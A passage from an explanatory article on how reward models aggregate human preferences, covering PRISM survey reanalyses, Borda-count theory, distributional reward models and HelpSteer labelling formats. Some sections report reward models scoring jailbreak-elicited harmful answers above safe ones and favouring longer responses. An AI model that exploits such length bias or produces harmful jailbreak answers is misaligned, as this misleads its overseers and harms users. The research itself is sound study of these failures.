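In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed 29,347 opening responses that 1,396 of these people had rated. The reanalysis focused on seven attributes from the survey: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the person's values. Most people had rated several of these as very important, and the averages for helpfulness and factuality were near 90. The researchers therefore measured each priority relative to the person's own average.

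They also measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were meant to capture the surveyed attributes, and the survey hadn't asked about the other five. For some of these features, the table shows how many points the rating changed when the feature increased by one standard deviation. The analysis compares responses to the same prompt and adjusts for the other features, the model and the response's position on the screen.

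| Feature of the response | Surveyed attribute it was meant to capture | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | None | +5.56 |
| Closer in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| More refusals or phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| More lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Fewer defects, such as unfinished sentences | Fluency | +1.58 |
| More words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

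Response length had the largest effect. People favoured longer responses more strongly when they had written a long prompt or raised a controversial topic, so the same person can weigh length differently between conversations.

The figure for length may not apply to long answers. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words, and the median response had 57. About 13% of responses stopped mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. An extra sentence probably matters more in a response this short than at the end of a 356-word answer about necklaces. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that length still mattered when 530 of the participants returned in 2025 to try newer models. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of winning. But these responses were short too, averaging about 260 to 360 characters depending on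 the model.

### Did people reward what they said they valued?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether people who prioritised an attribute also rewarded it more. They wrote the weight on attribute k in person i's ratings as

β_k + γ_k · S_ik

where β_k is the part of the weight that everyone shares and S_ik is the priority the person gave the attribute in the survey. A positive γ_k means that people who stated a higher priority rewarded the attribute more. With the seven text features as measures of the attributes, the average γ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08. The researchers therefore found no clear link between what people said and what they rewarded.

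People might not know their own criteria, as Nisbett and Wilson would suggest. But the text features were also crude. The researchers measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor test of whether a response is true. They compared each feature with participants' ratings of how well their favourite response had done on that attribute, and only the measures of fluency and diversity of viewpoints clearly tracked the ratings. Participants rated longer responses as more factual and informative.

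The researchers then tried two other measures. One combined all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' impressions of an attribute. The other used a model's reputation instead of the text, meaning other participants' average impression of the model's responses on that attribute.

| How the researchers measured an attribute | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature designed for it | 0.09 | 0.08 |
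| All text features, combined to predict impressions | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | 0.93 | 0.23 |

People who prioritised factuality tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found factual. They weren't just favouring models that were good in general, because pairing each priority with a model's reputation for a different attribute, such as factuality with creativity, lowered the average γ to −0.06.

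This comparison suggests that much of the apparent gap between what people say they want and how they rate responses is a measurement problem. If researchers count capitalised words but people care whether a response seems factual, the two won't match even if people know exactly what they want. The size of γ may also depend on how noisy each measure is, since a reputation averages many people's impressions. The researchers planned the first test and a check using reputations in advance but added the full comparison later, so it needs confirmation on other data.

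The comparison doesn't rule out limited self-knowledge. Nobody checked whether the responses were true, so someone who prioritised factuality may have rewarded responses that merely sounded factual, perhaps without realising that length contributed to this impression. Stated priorities therefore seem to show something about the impressions people reward, but little about which features of the text create them. A developer needs to know those features to stop a reward model from learning to favour length for its own sake.

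The reasons people gave for individual choices have the same limitation. They closely matched people's impressions of the chosen response, but hardly matched its measured text features. For example, someone who rated a response as helpful was likely to say they chose it because it was helpful. But people gave both their ratings and their reasons after the conversation, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

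### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants said more about length when they could use their own words. After each conversation, they wrote what had been good or bad about it. Using keyword rules, the researchers identified at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of people and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. According to the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would reward length by about 6 points less than someone who never made a request either way, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56 points. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings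 they had already given. The relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about how much weight people gave length.

Oddly, a request didn't detectably predict how much weight length carried in the conversation it was about, perhaps because some people complained about the long response they had just chosen. The keyword rules were also imperfect. An independent reader confirmed about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but estimated that the rules had missed around four fifths of all requests.

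Even so, the results suggest that developers should ask about visible features as well as abstract qualities. Asking "Do you usually want a short answer?" may predict someone's reaction to a 356-word answer better than asking "How important is helpfulness?" The researchers didn't test such a question, and people who complain about length unprompted may care about it more than most. Some criteria may also be hard to put into words.

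### Stable criteria that are hard to measure

PRISM also provides some evidence on whether people apply the same criteria from one conversation to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between people and between one person's conversations. People differed consistently in how they weighted several features, especially length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter response, all else being equal.

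We can't tell from PRISM who those people are. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations with stable differences as large as the ones they had found, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. A typical participant had held six conversations and rated about 21 opening responses. For comparison, participants in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed made 88 judgments on average, often with only two or three cues to weigh. (The evidence for stable differences also depends on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm them for length.)

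People's stated reasons were much more consistent, though that doesn't make them correct. The same random split gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 for how important people said each attribute had been.

The researchers then tested whether knowing more about a person helped predict their choices. A pooled model, which used the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how this accuracy changed with more information or a better model.

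| Change to the prediction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add how the person rated the same models in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

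The improvement from the best personal information was about an eighth as large as the improvement from the better pooled model. The researchers had little data on each person, so personal information might help more with a longer history. But a developer with only a few conversations per user would have done better to improve the pooled model first.

*PRISM-X* tests this more directly. It brought back people who had written a short description in 2023 of how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited it when given the chance. They then compared four responses to each of their opening prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred a model adapted to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials, one trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, and the original model in 22.0%. A version with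 a description of the person in its prompt won only 17.7%, even though for half the participants that description included a summary of their stated preferences and past choices. It lost largely because its responses were the shortest.

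## What happens when one score is fitted to mixed criteria?

A reward model gives each response one score for everyone, so it can give a higher score to the response that serves people worse on average, even if every labeller reads carefully and votes honestly.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer the short necklace answer and 40% strongly prefer the long one. The table shows how much each group values each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

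| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of labellers | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value to 40% of labellers | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

The long answer is better on average, because the majority likes it almost as much and the minority gets nothing from the short one. But a vote counts the same however much the labeller cares, so the short answer wins 60% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes puts the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, ahead. Collecting more votes would only confirm the 60%. (The averages assume that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, which choices between answers can't confirm.)

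Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a higher-stakes case in which a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading time, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

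Oddly, the score can improve if labellers are less consistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each labeller follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(short beats long) = σ(η · (value of short − value of long))

The number η measures how reliably people vote for the answer they value more. If η is 5, the majority chooses the short answer only 73% of the time, because its preference is weak, while the minority chooses the long one 99% of the time, so the long answer wins with 56% of all votes. If η is 10, the majority votes more reliably and the short answer wins with 53%. The randomness in people's votes therefore carries some information about how much they care.

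Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person contributes only one comparison, every training method does badly for some population. In the worst case, the best possible average value is at least about η/2 times what the method achieves, or about five times when η is 10. The loss may be much smaller on ordinary datasets.

### A compromise against the majority's favourite

Suppose there is also a medium answer of 150 words, and that 55% of labellers rank the answers short, medium, long, while the other 45% rank them medium, long, short. The table gives the share of votes each answer gets against each of the others.

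| | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Long | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

Labellers choose the short answer over each of the other two 55% of the time. Yet if the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the medium answer the highest score, 0.53 points above the short one, and so predicts that the short answer beats the medium one only 37% of the time. No three scores can fit all of these votes. The medium and long answers would need equal scores because they lose to the short answer by the same margin, but every labeller prefers medium to long.

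The winner also depends on which alternatives the labellers saw. If they had compared only the short and medium answers, the short one would have come first. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the chatbot's output. Even if the labellers' preferences stay the same, the short answer gets the top score when long answers make up less than 10% of the draws, and the medium answer gets it when long answers make up more. In a similar example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025), increasing the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

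Chatbots make this problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. Each paraphrase of the long necklace answer adds another comparison that the medium answer easily wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicates can substantially change the scores from standard training. It proposes giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as labellers, near-duplicates affected the weighted scores much less than the standard ones. A developer who uses this method still has to decide when two responses count as similar.

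Taking a majority vote on each pair before training can change the winner too. The short answer would win both its comparisons, the medium answer one and the long answer none, so the short answer would score highest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this step replaces one voting rule with another. A developer might think of it as just data cleaning.

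There is a good case for the medium answer here, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of labellers rank the short answer last. But compromises aren't always better. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest score despite having the lowest average value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of aggregation may help explain why some chatbots seem like "the safe average". This is plausible, but explicit safety training could produce the same impression.

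### The general result

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. For n possible responses, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ P(a beats b), summed over the responses b

P(a beats b) is the share of votes a wins against b, averaged over hidden context such as labellers or criteria. Response a gets a higher score than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

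The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal sampling of all pairs and a model that can give each response any score. Developers often add a penalty on large scores to keep them finite, which doesn't change the order of the responses. Halpern and colleagues give a version for unequal sampling, in which a response's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives the developer draws.

The theorem follows from how the loss changes as one response's score rises. The slope is the sum, over all rivals, of the response's predicted chance of winning minus its actual share of votes. At the minimum, this sum is zero for every response, so each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the three-answer example, the model predicts 0.37 wins for the short answer against the medium one and 0.73 against the long one. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the correct total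 of 1.10. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so the response with the most actual wins must get the highest score. With a penalty on large scores, the totals no longer match exactly, but the order is the same. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ernst Zermelo that predates Bradley and Terry's.

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because one network produces all the scores and changing one affects others. The theorem therefore describes what standard training aims for, and a real reward model may depart from it. For example, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank B above A even if every labeller prefers A.

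Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. In the three-answer example, the 55% who want the short answer could pretend to prefer the long answer to the medium one. The medium answer's total would then fall from 1.45 to 0.90, and the short answer would win with 1.10. Users who want to influence a chatbot might do this, though paid labellers have little reason to.

### When the score matches average value

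The Borda ranking agrees with average value if hidden context affects every response in the same way. For this result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people's departures from the average value are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each one, with mild conditions on its shape. Ordinary random error may roughly meet these conditions. The two-answer example doesn't, because people's values range from 0 to 1 for the short answer but only from 0.8 to 1 for the long one. Disagreement about a criterion such as length will often violate the conditions too, since some responses divide people more than others.

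Without such an assumption, no method can reliably recover the order of average values from anonymous votes. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. If half of labellers value response B at 3 and the other half at −1, B is better on average, with a value of 1. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, B is worse on average, with a value of −1, but the vote is 50–50 in both cases.

These are constructed examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Shirali and colleagues found a case in answers from 5,101 Americans about whether they would consider buying an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of four possible answers. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average value, but Borda count ranked the third first. A modest change in the sampling changed which answer Borda count ranked first. However, the researchers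 selected this question, and the values came from a statistical model of the groups. The case is evidence that reversals can occur in realistic data, but weaker evidence that they are common.

### Reward models on divided votes

A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this. They trained models based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then tested each on 500 new pairs. For each pair, they calculated the probability the model gave to the response it preferred, which is 0.5 if it scores both responses equally. They also had an LLM judge compare the responses and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie. The table gives the results for MultiPref.

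| New pairs | Reward model trained on majority labels | Reward model trained on every vote | LLM judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 73.1% |
| Labellers' preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 73.8% |
| Most labellers declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 42.6% |

Both reward models and the judge favoured one response about as strongly when labellers diverged as when they agreed, although the judge often identified ties. Training on every vote made the reward model less confident overall but no better at distinguishing pairs that divided labellers from pairs they agreed on.

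Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to represent disagreement. The problem lies more in how little the predictions differ between disputed and undisputed pairs than in their size. If three labellers prefer one response and a fourth strongly prefers the other, a prediction of 0.75 suits the pair well, but a good model should be much more confident when labellers agree.

The results for HelpSteer2 are less stark. The judge named a winner in 64.6% of agreed pairs, 57.3% of diverging pairs and 51.9% of ties. A reward model trained to predict average ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when they tied. These models therefore distinguished diverging pairs from the others to some extent.

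When one response in a divided pair complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.94. Such a judge would give a chatbot a lower score for asking, even though a developer might reasonably want it to ask.

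### Predicting a range of values

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how much people's values for a response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1, much as σ does in the Bradley–Terry model. A large spread in either response's values moves the prediction towards 50%. The categorical model instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values, so it doesn't assume a bell curve.

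The researchers tested both models on Anthropic's 2022 data, where some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. At first there was little hidden context to detect, because harmful requests mostly had harmlessness labels and ordinary requests had helpfulness labels, so the prompts revealed the criterion. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

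They then measured how much of the variation in value came from differences between responses, rather than from the spread within each one. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. The lower share with both revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about which criterion produced each label.

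The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one and how often it predicted people's choices about helpfulness.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Predicts helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
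| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious ranking scores each response by a value near the bottom of its predicted range, which the response should exceed 99% of the time. A harmful answer that is helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other then gets a low score. The improvement came from this caution, since the distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean score. The experiment measured only the reward models' preferences, and the researchers had made the conflict between the labels stronger than in the original data.

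### Detecting real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance model to use ties and the strength of each preference. Their model assumes that a labeller declares a tie if the two responses differ in value by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more than 1.5. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the actual shares. To allow for labellers who judge similar responses similarly, the model assumes a stronger correlation between the two values when more labellers declare a tie.

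Preference strength helps to distinguish responses that labellers value about equally from responses that divide them. Suppose the mean value of A is 0.5 points above that of B, and the values are independent. If both standard deviations are 1, about 24% of labellers should significantly prefer A and 8% should significantly prefer B. If both are 0.2, almost nobody should have a significant preference either way.

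To detect disagreement, the researchers calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B)

where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. A low result means that the means are close compared with the spread. For Bradley–Terry models, they used the gap between the scores alone. The table shows how often each model predicted individual labellers' choices, and its AUC for detecting pairs with significant preferences on both sides. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

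| Reward model | MultiPref: choices | MultiPref: AUC | HelpSteer2: choices | HelpSteer2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Adapted mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical, trained on 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

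The adapted model detected some disagreement without predicting choices any worse, whereas the original version predicted MultiPref choices barely better than chance. But the adapted model's AUC of 0.615 for detecting disagreement is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1.0).

A later paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tries to make the predicted ranges more meaningful. It points out that either/or votes can't determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. It proposes adding two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 80% chance of exceeding the first and a 30% chance of exceeding the second. Only one bell curve fits, with a mean of about 0.62 and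 a standard deviation of about 0.73. Adding the labels improved results on four datasets, including MultiPref. However, the labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so it is unclear how well the fitted spread reflects disagreement between people.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't show that half of people love a response and half hate it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit with a model that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score. Repeating the process gives many scores, which can form several peaks. The researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2 and found more pronounced peaks where people disagreed more.

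Several peaks don't necessarily mean several groups of people. When only preference labels are available, Wang and colleagues train the model with one fixed target for chosen responses and a lower one for rejected responses. A response that wins half its votes gets each target half the time, whether people split into two groups that disagree or everyone picks at random.

### What detection doesn't solve

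Once a developer has detected a divided pair, the simplest option is to remove it. Zhang and colleagues used their categorical model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Removing such prompts makes sense for a benchmark that compares general ability, but a deployed chatbot still has to respond to them.

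Detecting disagreement also doesn't show why people disagree or which answer a particular user wants. Predicting a range of scores doesn't fix the two-answer example either. In the mean-and-variance formula, a response that wins more than half the votes against another must have the higher mean, so the short answer, with 60% of the votes, would still rank higher.

Cautious ranking could favour the long answer if the model learned from other comparisons that the short one divides people more. But this ranking gives extra weight to the people who like a response least. That is sensible for instructions that could hurt someone, but less so for poems, where it would favour those that nobody minds over those that many people love.

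### The case for a single score

The best argument for a single score is that a chatbot must still choose one answer. When someone's first message asks about necklaces, the chatbot may be unable to tell whether they want 53 words or 356. Shirali and colleagues argue that a common policy is essential when a system can't observe what type of user it is serving. They add that a common policy may be preferable even when the system can, if a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

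Disagreements about single responses can also cancel out when many comparisons are combined to rank models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the expert majority and the crowdworker majority chose opposite winners in about one in eleven MultiPref comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. This suggests that such disagreements matter little for identifying the best model overall, although six models is a small sample. They could still affect training, because the reward model scores individual responses.

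A developer could also train on the votes without converting them into scores. Nash learning from human feedback aims for the chatbot whose responses do best against the strongest possible rival. If preferences are circular, it can mix several responses. Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst-case loss of average value is as small as any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, while standard training can do far worse. But the developer still has to decide whose preferences should prevail. In the three-answer example, Nash learning would always give the short answer, because it beats both of the others, and 45% of people would always get their last choice.

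Having to choose one answer therefore justifies combining people's preferences, but not letting the loss function and the sample of responses determine how they are combined. To choose a method deliberately, a developer needs more information than anonymous votes provide. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each labeller are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population.

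## How can labellers record each criterion separately?

A developer who wants to know why one response won can ask labellers for more than a choice. The table shows what different formats might store if a labeller prefers the 356-word necklace answer. (The entries are invented.)

| Format | What it might store | What it adds to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | The long answer wins | – |
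| Strength of preference | The long answer is slightly better | Whether the choice was close |
| A choice per criterion | The long answer wins on completeness, the short one wins on brevity, and they tie on correctness | Which criteria conflicted |
| Attribute ratings from 0 to 4 | Long answer: helpfulness 3, correctness 4, verbosity 4. Short answer: helpfulness 3, correctness 3, verbosity 1 | How much of each quality a response has |
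| Written reason | "The checklist helps if you don't know her taste" | Criteria that the developer didn't think to list |
| Mark on a passage | The fifth item in the long answer's list is irrelevant | Where the problem is |
| Tags | Long answer "complete", short answer "superficial" | A quick reason from a fixed list |

Even the detailed formats don't record how much each criterion counted. A choice per criterion shows that completeness outweighed brevity in this case, but not by how much. The developer can combine formats to fill such gaps, for example by also asking how strong the overall preference is. But more questions don't guarantee accurate answers, since compar:IA's visitors tagged the same text as less complete when it appeared all at once.

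### Five ratings for each response

The chip company NVIDIA has published a series of datasets that use several of these formats. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected in *HelpSteer* that public preference datasets don't specify what makes a response helpful, so a model trained on them may learn to prefer long but unhelpful responses. They had labellers rate about 37,000 responses for overall helpfulness and four other attributes. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had labellers rate two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on the same attributes.

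HelpSteer2's labellers gave each attribute a score from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response and how well it fits what the user wanted.
- Correctness covers factual accuracy and completeness.
- Coherence covers clarity, consistency and the absence of repetition.
- Complexity runs from words a child would understand to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity runs from succinct to long-winded or detailed.

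A high score for complexity or verbosity means that the labeller found the response complex or long, not that they liked it. If a labeller gives the long necklace answer 4 for verbosity, the developer still doesn't know whether they minded the length. To find out, the developer has to compare the labeller's helpfulness ratings for longer and shorter responses.

Labellers also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information or contradictions, and said how confident they were about correctness. Two necklace answers might both get 3 for correctness, but the boxes can show that one gets a fact wrong and the other leaves something out.

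Ratings also let developers compare responses to different prompts. A helpfulness rating of 4 is supposed to mean "extremely helpful" on every prompt, so a developer can, for instance, discard all responses rated below 3. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another.

Rating each criterion separately doesn't guarantee useful data, though. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer and on HelpSteer2, then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model should score the better response higher. It scored 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. A model trained on the plain choices in HH-RLHF fell between the two, at 73.9%. HelpSteer had one labeller per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least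 three and used responses from stronger and more varied models.

### Ratings and choices for the same pairs

A fair comparison of the two formats must use the same prompts and responses for both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provided such a comparison by releasing choices that the HelpSteer2 labellers had made after rating both responses. Labellers could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The labellers also wrote a reason for each choice.

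For these choices, the guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They treated an incomplete answer as less correct and mentioned needless verbosity only under clarity. The long necklace answer could therefore win on completeness or formatting before a labeller considered its length. But if the responses were otherwise tied, labellers had to prefer the shorter one.

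To train on ratings, the researchers had the reward model predict the scores and penalised the squared error. To train on choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model in several versions. The most accurate version multiplied the usual loss by the strength of the preference:

L = −m · ln σ(r_c − r_r)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13 for a pair labelled "slightly better" and 6.38 for one labelled "much better". Training therefore corrects mistakes more strongly on clear-cut pairs.

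| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Ratings and choices worked about equally well once training took the strength of preferences into account. The researchers used RewardBench both to pick the best of several saved versions of each model and to report its score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

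The combined model was trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on the choices. (Extrapolation pushes the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage moved them.) The choices seem to have added information, because a model whose second stage used choices inferred from the ratings scored only 92.9, no better than one trained on the ratings alone. One reason is that a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

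The model trained on all five attributes scored slightly lower on RewardBench than the one trained on helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had searched for the attribute weights that gave the best score. One overall rating was therefore enough for picking the better response, which is all RewardBench tests. A developer may still want the other four ratings to see why a response scored well or to change the weights later.

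The labellers' choices were not fully independent of their scores, because they chose immediately after scoring both responses on five attributes. Scoring first may have made them choose more carefully, or encouraged them to choose whichever response they had just rated higher. Labellers who choose without scoring first might produce different data.

Even with this extra care, the chatbot wrote more after training. When the researchers used the best reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1, the chatbot's average response on one benchmark grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. They argue that the extra text was useful because the chatbot also did well on a test that adjusts for length. However, an LLM graded that test, so the result doesn't show whether people would have wanted the longer responses.

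### What written reasons add

Labellers who write reasons for their preferences can mention anything, including criteria that the developer forgot. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reasons averaged about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the criteria in them. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of the reasons, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Only 1.4% covered whether a response matched the user's views or writing style.

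The low figure for sycophancy may understate how often flattery influenced labellers, although the researchers take it as a sign that their guidance kept labellers focused on substance. People often fail to mention what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson found with the stockings, and few labellers would write that they chose a response because it flattered the user. The labellers had also just rated five named attributes, which probably made them the first reasons to come to mind.

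Training on the labellers' reasons made the reward model less accurate. The researchers used the reasons as examples to train a model to compare two responses in writing and then name the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained in the same way to name only the winner scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that a model may learn why a response is better more effectively from labellers' choices than from their reasons. But they had only about 6,600 pairs and had given labellers little guidance on writing reasons, so they caution that more structured reasons might work better.

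In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the seven options and shortened the reasons to between 10 and 50 words. They collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 labellers, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. They describe no attribute ratings for these pairs, and the main text doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that the extra attributes had previously taken labellers' time without improving accuracy on RewardBench.

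The programming pairs show a disadvantage of recording only an overall preference. Under the guidelines, labellers had to consider whether the code worked, had enough comments and followed established style. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 54.8% on coding questions from the benchmark JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on the science pairs scored 66.7% on the same questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention to comments and style caused the poor result. If labellers had rated correctness and readability separately, a developer could have tested this by training on correctness alone.

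The choices didn't solve the length problem that motivated the first HelpSteer either. A reward model trained on the English pairs gave the better of two concise responses the higher score 84.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the worse responses with longer versions, this fell to 59.8%. For a model trained on the other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the problem depends on the data as well as the format.

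### Marking the fault

A rating applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show which part was good or bad. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, is an early attempt to train on more precise feedback. The paper points out that a single reward for a long text gives the model little to learn from, and that labellers struggle to compare two texts with different mixtures of faults. It proposes having people identify the type of each error and where it occurs.

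Suppose the long necklace answer contains one false claim about silver and one irrelevant item. A labeller could mark the claim as false and the item as irrelevant. Training could then penalise only those passages, whereas a low overall rating would penalise the useful advice too. Labellers can't mark missing information this way, so the format needs a separate label for omissions.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected such labels for AI agents that send emails and messages on a user's behalf. A good message leaves out private information but includes everything the recipient needs. For each of 1,350 pairs of messages, labellers recorded whether each message leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted relevant information, and which message they preferred. They described every leak or omission in at least six words and explained their preference in at least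 12.

In one example, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer about families who need food rations. One message gives the families' names, sizes and registration numbers, as requested, while the other adds medical notes about the children. A labeller marked the second message as a leak, identified the medical details as the leaked information, and preferred the first message. A preference label alone would have recorded only that the labeller preferred the first message, and a reward model trained on it might have learned to favour that message for being shorter.

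### Did the separate labels improve training?

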